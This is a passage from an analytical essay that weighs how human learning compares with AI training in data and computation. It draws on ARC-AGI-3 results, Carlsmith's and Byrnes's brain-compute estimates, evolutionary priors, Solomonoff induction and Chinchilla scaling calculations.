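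There is some evidence that the right assumptions can save a deep network a lot of data too, at least in a narrow domain whose structure its designers already understand. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. The designers preserved the two-dimensional layout of the grids, which a language model normally reads as one long string, and trained the network on altered copies of the examples. It solved about 76% of the public test puzzles after about four hours on one data-center GPU. This is the company's own account, and the same approach reached only about 17% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

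### What a genome can carry

People get their assumptions from evolution or from earlier experience. The genome limits how much can come from evolution. Patel gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but that allows a whole byte for each base pair. A base pair has four possible values, so it holds 2 bits:

3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 750 megabytes

Only 1% to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and only a fraction of the whole genome concerns the brain. Patel estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would take up 5 terabytes, more than 6,000 times the capacity of the entire genome. The genome also couldn't specify the brain's connections one by one, because even one bit for each of 150 trillion synapses would take almost 19 terabytes.

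Evolution could have given people a powerful prior, though not anything like the parameters of a trained model. A prior can be useful even if it takes up few bytes. EMPA's assumptions, for example, are a short list of object types, interactions and goals, and a few megabytes could hold a great many assumptions of that kind.

Evolution could have given people three different things. One is knowledge, such as the expectation that objects move as connected wholes. Dubey and colleagues cite studies that find this expectation in two-month-old infants. Infants start to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognize individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The expectations that appear earliest are also the ones whose removal hurt adult players most. This suggests that the earliest expectations may be inherited, but a two-month-old has already been awake for hundreds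 of hours, so they could still be learned.

Evolution could also have supplied an architecture, meaning how the brain's parts connect and the rules for changing those connections. The convolutional network in Dubey's agent is an artificial example, since its design biases it toward some conclusions before any training. Patel thinks evolution mostly supplied the architecture and the objectives of learning, and that the equivalent of setting parameters happens within a lifetime.

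Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher whom Patel interviewed, puts more weight on those objectives. He proposes that the genome encodes a rich set of reward signals that determine what the brain learns from. Knoche lists hunger, pain, social signals, curiosity and surprise, and finds the evidence strongest for curiosity. Some Atari games give almost no reward until the player has done many things right, and programs that explore at random make little or no progress in them. Agent57, a DeepMind program that also rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. Dubey's agent also had a curiosity reward, and a standard algorithm without one didn't come close to finishing even the small game in 10 million steps.

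Knoche thinks rewards explain part of the gap, but that recreating some of them could take a lot of computation. Curiosity may be simple enough to rediscover, but evolution tuned the more peculiar human drives over hundreds of millions of years. According to Knoche, Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the gap and attributes it mainly to an undiscovered way of learning and using a world model.

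Byrnes also doubts that inherited knowledge explains much, because he believes the cortex is a uniform learner that starts out random and so knows very little about anything in particular. In *Foom & Doom 1* he describes it as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and none of it selected for skill with rockets or robots, yet people can learn to control an unfamiliar robot within a few hours.

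This is a reasonable argument against specific inherited knowledge, but it is weaker against general notions such as objects, causes and goals, which would help with rockets and robots as much as with anything on the savannah. The uniformity of the cortex is also uncertain. Byrnes says nobody knows how the cortex works and that dozens of theories about its layers contradict one another, so anatomical similarity can't settle whether every region learns the same way. His claim also allows that the rest of the brain could supply inherited rewards and reflexes.

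Some of what evolution may have supplied is compatible with premise 3, because a developer would count a compact architecture or a curiosity reward as part of the learning algorithm. If evolution encoded one in a few megabytes, a research team might find it too. Inherited priors would count against the premise only if they were too intricate to rediscover easily. Knowledge from a person's earlier life is a stronger challenge to the premise, because a machine would have to learn it from data whatever its designers discovered.

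### A trained model in an unfamiliar game

If people learn quickly because of earlier experience, the fair comparison for an adult learning a new task is a model that has finished its training. Such a model can learn from its prompt, the text or images it receives when somebody uses it, while its parameters stay fixed. As it reads, each layer of the network combines information from different parts of the prompt, and the resulting internal activity comes to represent the new task well enough for the model to perform it. Knoche says that a frontier model can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, and adopts a software project's conventions within a session. He compares this to a child who hears "zebra" for the first time and already has a concept to attach the word to.

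*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of puzzle games designed to compare people and AI systems on equal terms, using tasks that are new to both. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells and accepts a handful of commands. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers excluded letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games, so that players need only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents.

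Ten members of the public try each game, and the foundation keeps it only if at least two of them finish every level. The common claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one public game in which six of the ten players finished all seven levels and one finished none.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people. If an agent completes a level in *a* actions and the human baseline is *h*, its score for that level is:

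min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The baseline is the upper median of the people who completed the level, for example the third best of five. (The foundation's paper prints the 1.15 inside the square, which would allow scores of 132%, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. *VISTA* (2026), a paper that uses the official scorer, puts the 1.15 outside, as above.) Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck therefore scores 6/15, or 40%. The total is the average over all games, and no game can contribute more than 100%.

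ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. The benchmark therefore measures data efficiency but not compute efficiency, and the Ponderer from the earlier example would do better on it than the Skimmer.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, people were far ahead of AI models. In the paper's April revision, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the most common failure was that a model correctly noticed what a single action did, such as rotating an object, but misunderstood how the game worked.

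Some of the deficit came from the harness, the software that passes each frame of a game to a model and sends back the model's move. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning and condensed the older parts of long sessions. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

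OpenAI's next flagship model showed the same difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, reports two scores, both records at the time. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. Lowering the reasoning setting from maximum to medium reduced the Standard score to 38.6%, while the adapter score stayed above 98%.

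Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that the adapter is proprietary and rival developers can't use it, which is a good reason to prefer the 62.7% score when ranking companies. The higher score seems more relevant for a comparison with people, because a human player also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to R&D World, that figure comes from a run with the adapter at maximum effort and covers the levels Astra completed. Astra averaged 51.7% fewer moves on those levels.

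Astra also wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. EMPA does something similar, but Tsividis and colleagues gave it its language of rules, while Astra, a deep network, made up its own. Byrnes's objection that EMPA isn't deep learning matters less if a trained network can arrive at a similar method by itself.

OpenAI could have trained Astra on many games of this type, which would make the private test games more familiar to it than to the human testers. The foundation suspects something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' exact color code although it wasn't in the prompt. Live Science also reports the foundation's warning that these closed, predictable games lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

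Astra's adapter run scored 99.9% but cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while the human testers earned around $20 a game. Price is a crude measure of computation, but the difference fits Knoche's view that machines can become more data-efficient by using more computation.

Even with those doubts, the result is strong evidence that a deep network with a good enough prior can learn a short, unfamiliar task from about as little experience as a person needs. It doesn't explain how people acquire their own prior from just a genome and one lifetime of experience, while Astra's came from a vast amount of training data.

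### Hundreds of experts for one skill

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that a good prior doesn't remove the problem, because developers still need enormous amounts of data to add a skill to a model that has finished pretraining. By his account, each skill takes at least several hundred human experts, who write sample solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up grading criteria. Companies that recruit these experts advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. An educated person doesn't need nearly as many teachers to learn another programming language.

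The models also practice each task far more often than people do. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt it hundreds or thousands of times. The method rewards successful attempts, so the model can't learn from it unless some attempts succeed, which is partly why developers need the experts' examples first. A commenter on Knoche's essay pointed to this part of Patel's case and estimated that models need about 100 times as much data as people for each additional skill.

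If Patel is right, a broad prior doesn't by itself give a model human data efficiency, and something else must explain part of the gap. But his evidence is mostly job advertisements and the data industry's revenue, which show what developers buy. That may be much more than a model would need to reach the level of a competent beginner. Developers want a skill to work reliably for millions of users with different requests, and a person who has just learned a programming language wouldn't meet that standard either. Nobody seems to have trained people and a model to the same level in the same new skill and counted the examples each needed.

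Patel's account and Astra's result can both be right, because they concern different kinds of learning. An ARC-AGI-3 game fits in the prompt, responds to every move and shows when a level is complete. The model learns to play it without changing its parameters. A securities lawyer's skill takes years to build, relies on a lot of unwritten knowledge and has no quick test of success. The foundation's paper argued in April that reasoning models work well only where they already have enough knowledge of a field and an exact way to check answers. Astra's result has since weakened the claim about prior knowledge, at least for short games. The claim about checking answers still stands and fits Patel's examples.

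### Separating the prior from the algorithm

Byrnes's hypothetical driving test is the right sort of experiment because it gives the machine 18 years of varied experience before its 30 hours on the road, so the machine couldn't fail just because it had never seen a road. Earlier experience would explain most of the gap in driving if the machine drove as well as the teenager, but something else about people would have to explain it if the machine failed.

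If a machine given a teenager's experience failed to learn what the teenager learns, that wouldn't show that the teenager has a better learning rule, because the teenager also has a brain that evolution shaped. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train several machines on the same experience, some with a plain network and others with built-in features that might play the role of evolution's contribution, such as an architecture that favors objects or a reward for curiosity. They could then change the learning rule while keeping the built-in features fixed. The networks trained on children's head-camera videos are a small start, but they can't act as a child can, and the most accurate ones used vision systems trained on internet images.

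Researchers could run smaller tests now. They could give a deep network the same list of objects and the same assumptions about rules that EMPA receives. If it then learned as quickly as EMPA, the prior would explain most of EMPA's advantage over Double DQN. If it still needed thousands of times as many steps, most of the advantage would come from how EMPA searches, explores and plans. Researchers could also have a model like Astra play the masked versions of Dubey's game. People took 11 times as long without their usual cues. If a trained model slowed down by a similar factor, it would probably be relying on much the same kind of prior.

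## How much computation human learning takes

Premise 2 is that human learning takes less computation than frontier training runs. Researchers can estimate the computation in a training run fairly well. A brain doesn't add and multiply decimal numbers, so researchers instead estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does, assuming the right software already existed. Multiplying that rate by the length of a childhood gives a total to compare with a training run.

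*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the estimate that Byrnes and others start from. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. He looked for a rate of computation that would be enough, which may be far above the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river but not the fewest that would work.

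### Counting events at synapses

A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through synapses. Each arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and if the voltage gets high enough, that neuron fires too. Carlsmith's main method counts how often a spike crosses a synapse anywhere in the brain and gives each crossing a cost:

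10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Because spikes take a lot of energy, Carlsmith uses a much lower average firing rate than several older estimates, which used a rate near 100 spikes a second. Neurons can fire faster than that, but by one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain consumes.

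The low estimate of 1 FLOP each time a spike crosses a synapse counts only a single addition to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high estimate of 100 FLOP includes computing how the synapse's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, which one researcher puts at 40 FLOP, and leaves some room for processes that neuroscientists don't yet understand.

This method assumes that a computer can ignore a synapse until a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, and each update could take several FLOP. The method also assumes that deciding when a neuron fires takes little compute. Carlsmith cites 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron for the very simple integrate-and-fire model and about 1.2 million for the more realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model. For 100 billion neurons, the simple model comes to about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the realistic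 one to about 10¹⁷. The choice of neuron model can therefore affect the estimate as much as the number of synapses does.

### Imitating a single neuron

Real neurons may do much more than add up their inputs, because dendrites, the branching fibers that receive signals, can also process them. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) measured how complicated one neuron is by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a large cell from a rat's cortex. The networks received the same incoming spikes as the simulated cell and had to predict whether it would fire in each millisecond.

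A network with a single hidden unit could reproduce an integrate-and-fire neuron, but the cortical cell needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Most of this complexity came from the current through NMDA receptors. That current depends on the voltage that neighboring synapses produce, so inputs interact instead of just adding up. Without it, a network with one hidden layer was enough. The published version of the study, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, gives five to eight layers for the full cell.

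Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions each millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 100 billion neurons, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, 20,000 times the top of his range.

He doesn't take this as strong evidence, for several reasons. A smaller network might imitate the cell equally well, as Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledge. The brain may not depend on the exact millisecond of each spike. And a system may do less useful computation than it takes to predict it. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Multiplying by 100 billion also treats every neuron as a large cortical cell. Byrnes cites about 20 billion neurons for the whole neocortex, which would lower the total to 4 × 10²⁰ if the rest of the brain needed little computation.

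Carlsmith also describes an argument by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, that dendrites can't add much computation because they branch like a tree. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at 1 FLOP each and then performs one operation that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and perform their own 10-FLOP operation before the cell body combines the results, the total is only 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total would rise only about elevenfold. But this argument assumes that the computer processes every input at every time step. If it processes an input only when a spike arrives, as Carlsmith's low figures assume, updating hundreds of branches every millisecond could multiply the computation by 100 or more.

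Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether a real cortical neuron can be taught a task that their network could perform, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very skeptical that a single neuron could do it.

### Scaling up from a function

Another method takes the computation a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a billion calculations a second would do the work of the retina, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ a second for the whole brain. In 2019 Eric Drexler started from deep learning systems for images, speech and translation, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was enough to match the whole brain.

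These figures fall within Carlsmith's range, but he gives them less weight because an artificial system may not do everything the tissue does, and the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain. The estimates also vary greatly with how the system imitates the retina. Some networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells use 10⁷ FLOP/s or more per cell. The retina has about a million output cells, so if no computation were shared between cells, imitating the retina this way would take at least 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina.

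Physics limits how much computation the brain can do. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. The true number is probably far lower, since much of the energy goes to moving signals, which doesn't have to involve computation.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do the brain's work, and puts the chance that it requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He stresses how little neuroscientists understand. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of its wiring since 1986, but when he wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Lack of computing power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

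### Eighteen years in FLOP

Eighteen years last about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, sleep included. At Carlsmith's central figure, growing up takes:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, but these figures are rougher because OpenAI and xAI haven't published the same details.

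| Assumed rate of the brain (FLOP/s) | Total for 18 years (FLOP) | GPT-4's training divided by this total | Grok 4's training divided by this total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | 3,500 | 88,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² | 350 | 8,800 |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 35 | 880 |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.35 | 9 |
| 2 × 10²¹ (every neuron a seven-layer network) | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0004 |

Premise 2 holds for Grok 4 across Carlsmith's whole range. For GPT-4 it fails at the top of the range, where a childhood takes nearly three times as much computation as the model's training. Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, and the largest training runs since then have probably used more computation. The premise gets easier to satisfy as training runs grow, because the amount of computation in a childhood stays the same. Training a smaller model can take less computation than a childhood. A commenter on one of Byrnes's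 posts put GPT-3's training at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of what an 18-year-old has used at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The computation gap also depends heavily on the data gap. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a person who has heard and read 200 million words by age 18 has used about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word. Llama 3.1-405B used 2.4 × 10¹² per token, roughly 1,200 times less, but its corpus was 75,000 times as large, so its total was still about 60 times higher. Most of the person's computation went to seeing, moving and other brain functions. But even if only a tenth went to language, the person used over 100 times as much per word as the model did per token. On these figures, people learn with less computation only because they need so much less data, which matches Knoche's explanation.

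Byrnes reached a similar result for a single thought. He guesses that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds and that a tenth of the cortex does the sort of work GPT-3 does. If the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that tenth uses 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought. Running GPT-3 forward once and backward once to adjust its parameters takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much.

### Why Byrnes expects 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less

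Byrnes bases his estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) on Carlsmith's count of synaptic events, but lowers its upper end from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁴ a second. He thinks the highest synapse counts wrongly assume that all neurons have as many connections as large cortical cells, and he prefers a firing rate nearer 0.1 than 1 spike a second. He counts 1 FLOP for each event, partly because, according to one theory of cortical neurons, much of what dendrites do amounts to simple AND and OR operations.

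Byrnes's most important argument is that a programmer wouldn't need to copy neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can do vastly more work by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Byrnes later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a game console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A nearly perfect imitation of the console strained a 3-gigahertz PC, although 25-megahertz PCs had run rougher but playable versions in the 1990s. He thinks that programming the brain's learning method directly might take about 100 times less computation than simulating its neurons, so he regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound.

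He admits that he does not justify the factor of 100. We can tell how much computation the calculator simulation wastes because we understand multiplication, but we don't understand the cortex well enough to say how much of its activity a programmer could leave out. If synaptic events are the brain's equivalent of the multiplications in an artificial network, most of them may be necessary. His reduced count of synaptic events is better supported, and by itself it implies a requirement of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, if one operation per event is enough.

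When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AI matching people would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after the first such AI appeared. Byrnes thought this figure was at least 3,000 times too high, and suspected that the forecasters had assumed no important improvements in algorithms.

### Training on one gaming GPU

Byrnes's bound is close to the speed of an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming GPU that performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In 2023 he gave a 75% chance that a PC with one such card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. The forecast was for about three years after the method for building such an AI became widely known, which allowed time to make the method more efficient.

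Byrnes then argues that raising an engineer to age 20 takes only about 20 times as much computation as the engineer's brain uses in a year of work. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that training could take several hundred million times as much computation as a year's use. If brain-like AI has the human ratio of training to yearly use, hardware that can run it can also train it in a reasonable time.

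In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says that training a new system from scratch would take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. A footnote gives the baseline as GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would need 2 × 10²² FLOP. Spread over 18 years, that is 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is within his estimate for the brain. He assumes that a machine could match the brain's efficiency and that his estimate for the brain is correct.

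At 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, one card would take 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years. Finishing in two weeks would require about 200 cards running at full speed, and chips usually run well below full speed in real training runs. Byrnes writes in another footnote that one consumer GPU might take "many months" and that he actually expects researchers to use at least ten H100s (Nvidia data-center chips).

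These figures are roughly consistent if less precise arithmetic is good enough. According to a commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, an RTX 4090 can approach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the type of calculation it does best, which would cut eight years to about eight months. Ten H100s at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would take a little over three weeks. A small company could easily rent ten H100s, and the run would be far below the computing thresholds in current AI laws.

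The first working brain-like system would probably need more compute than human learning does. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects early versions to be perhaps 1,000 times less compute efficient than the brain, and thinks closing that gap will take a while. If 18 years of human learning takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, such a system would need 6 × 10²⁶, slightly more than Grok 4's training. Even with Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10²² for human learning, it would need as much as GPT-4's training. A small group would not be able to carry out either training run.

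Byrnes answers that researchers with little hardware would make a method more efficient while it still looked unimpressive, because nobody wants to wait a year for a result. But he also says that if his estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, the most likely reason is that researchers miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with more computing power.

### Memory and bandwidth

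A learner needs memory to store what it has learned. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses takes one byte, storing them all would take 100 terabytes, or more than 4,000 RTX 4090 cards with 24 gigabytes each. Jacob Cannell, an AI writer whose criticism Byrnes discusses, estimates that training a human-level system would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory, even if one GPU could do all the arithmetic. Another commenter, a computer engineer, also arrived at nearly 1,000 data-center GPUs and guessed they would cost $50 million. Large AI companies could easily afford that, but a group in a basement couldn't.

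Byrnes replies that the brain stores information very inefficiently in its synapses. He guesses that GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes and holds about 100 times as much knowledge of words and facts as a person. That implies 1 gigabyte for the tenth of the cortex that stores such knowledge and 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex, or only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He suggests that a brain may need 1,000 synapses to use one piece of information in 1,000 different calculations, while a computer can store it once and look it up each time.

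In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes says this barely changes his conclusion, but 100 gigabytes is four times what the card can hold.

Byrnes also conceded that a learner may need much more capacity than it ends up using, perhaps to keep track of a huge number of tentative ideas, nearly all of them wrong. This is a bigger problem for training than for running a finished system, since a developer can compress a model once it has learned. He guessed, without measurements to support it, that fewer than 1% of synaptic events involve those tentative ideas. If so, a machine could perhaps keep them in slower, cheaper memory.

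Moving the data may be harder than storing it. The card reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read 10 gigabytes of knowledge 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks that is plenty, since people seem to use only a small part of what they know at any moment. The commenter who gave the card's higher speed disagreed. GPUs are fast when they fetch a block of parameters once and use it on many inputs together, but each neuron in the brain connects to a tiny fraction of the others, and most neurons are silent at any moment. Filling in the missing connections with zeros would raise the requirement from 10¹⁴ to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Even without that waste, the commenter calculated, one brain would need about a byte from memory for each operation, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which would take 100 cards to supply.

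These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could copy the brain's wiring onto a single card. But Byrnes proposes that a programmer could instead replace large groups of neurons with something simpler that suits a GPU. He may be right, but nobody has found the algorithm this would require, so the claim about one gaming GPU is still conjecture, even if the brain needs only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

The brain proves that some physical system can learn with this little computation, but a GPU may not be able to. Each synapse both stores information and computes with it, while a GPU has to move data between its memory and its processors. Carlsmith sets this problem aside by assuming enough memory and fast enough connections, and warns that his estimates can't show which actual computers would match a brain. Byrnes accepts that some hardware may suit an algorithm much better than other hardware, but points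 out that chips have advantages too. He believes that the cerebellum, which has about half the brain's neurons by his count, exists mainly to make up for slow nerve signals, a problem that chips don't have.

### The cost of evolution's search

The lifetime total excludes the evolution that produced a brain able to learn so well. In a 2020 report on forecasting AI from biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to repeat that evolution. She multiplied roughly 10²⁵ FLOP/s, for all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, by about a billion years, rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. The result is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4.

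The fair comparison is between a childhood and one training run, and between evolution and the whole history of AI research. Evolution ran once and every child inherits the result, so we should not add evolution's computation to each child's total. Similarly, once a learning algorithm is published, other people could use it without repeating the research that produced it. Developers' training totals also leave out the failed experiments, earlier models and human thought that led to the final run.

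Evolution's total computation matters more for premise 4, that a small group could find the method. It is probably far more than researchers would need, because evolution tried changes blindly, learned little from each death, and mostly wasn't selecting for intelligence. Researchers can reason about why something failed. Byrnes thinks the brain's inherited design includes some finely tuned settings, but that a small team could find them by trial and error. If the search needed even a billionth of evolution's computation, however, it would take 10³² FLOP, or 200,000 times as much as Grok 4's training. The small amount of computation in a childhood doesn't show which of these possibilities is right.

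### The brain and the efficiency limit

The claim that the brain learns with less computation than AI does not imply that AI is far from the efficiency limit, or vice versa. If the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a childhood takes more computation than GPT-4's training. Today's methods could still be very wasteful, because there was no selection pressure to minimize FLOP and the brain could be wasteful too.

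Scaling laws for language models even give a reason to think the brain uses its computation poorly. They suggest that a network as large as the brain should train on millions of years of experience to get the most from its computation. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, has argued that people train for much less time because their lives are short. If the same laws applied to brains, a smaller network trained on far more data could do as well with less computation. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that the laws apply to the cortex, which he believes learns in a very different way.

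If the brain needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a learner with the right prior could reach adult human ability with 6 × 10²³ FLOP or less. Current methods would then have a lot of room for improvement on the things people do better than AI. But Grok 4 also stores far more knowledge than any 18-year-old. The minimum computation needed for all its abilities might be well above what a childhood takes, and we can't tell from any estimate of the brain's speed how close Grok 4's training came to that minimum.

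## How far data needs can be cut, and at what cost in computation

To judge premise 3, that a better algorithm could close the gaps, it helps to know how much of the data gap existing methods can close. Developers had little reason to find out while new text was plentiful, but that is changing. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining quadruples every year. Researchers now ask how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of data if computation is unlimited.

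### An ideal learner that nobody can run

Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, is a predictor that no other learner can beat by much. It gives every possible computer program a starting weight of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the program's length in bits. It drops each program whose output conflicts with the data so far, and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. If the rule behind the data is K bits long, that rule starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ and never loses it. Taking logarithms gives a limit on the predictor's total error, which also holds when the rule involves chance:

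surprise of the predictor ≤ surprise of someone who knew the rule all along + K bits

The extra K bits are the total for the whole stream of data, however long it runs. For yes-or-no predictions, Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most about 0.35 × K on average. If the rule is 1,000 bits long, the predicted probabilities would be off by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times in total, on average.

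A learner of this kind picks up simple rules from very little data, but it has to be given facts that don't follow from general principles, such as a stranger's phone number. Byrnes guesses that GPT-3's knowledge would compress to 100 gigabytes, or 8 × 10¹¹ bits. If that is right and a token carries about 4 bits of new information, as Knoche estimates, even the best possible algorithm would need at least 200 billion tokens to acquire that knowledge, about 1,000 times what a person hears and reads by age 20.

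Nobody can build Solomonoff's predictor, because it would have to determine which programs will eventually produce an output and which will run forever, and no algorithm can do that for every program. A search limited to short, fast programs is possible in principle, but each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try. EMPA, the game-playing program with built-in assumptions, could describe a game with ten kinds of object in 3.6 × 10³⁷ ways. Using one FLOP on each description would take about 70 billion times the computation of Grok 4's training. EMPA avoids this by searching cleverly, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for everything a person learns. Solomonoff's result therefore shows that learners could need much less data than today's models do, but not that anyone could run them with the computation available.

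### What a larger network saves

Larger networks learn more from each token, and the brain is a very large network, so size is an obvious candidate for explaining the gap. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the standard formula for this in 2022, and researchers call it the Chinchilla law after the model in that study:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other two terms are the loss added by limited parameters and by limited data.

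Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget can increase N only by reducing D, and vice versa. The loss is lowest when a 1% increase in either would reduce it by the same amount, which happens when αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ. At that point the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty, and their sum is (1 + β/α) × B/Dᵝ.

Making the network infinitely large removes the size penalty. The developer can then use less data, D′, until the data penalty alone equals the old total:

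B/D′ᵝ = (1 + β/α) × B/Dᵝ, so D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, an infinitely large network needs about 8.5 times less data. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the original results in 2024 and got α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which reduces the factor to about 7. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted new runs with models of up to 600 million parameters. Their values, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435, also give a factor of about 8.5, but with a margin of error from about 6 to 13.

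Most of this saving comes early and the rest costs far more. Using the 2024 constants and starting from a compute-optimal model:

| Reduction in data | Increase in network size | Increase in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 17 times | 4.3 times |
| 6 times | 450 times | 75 times |
| 7 times | 240,000 times | 35,000 times |

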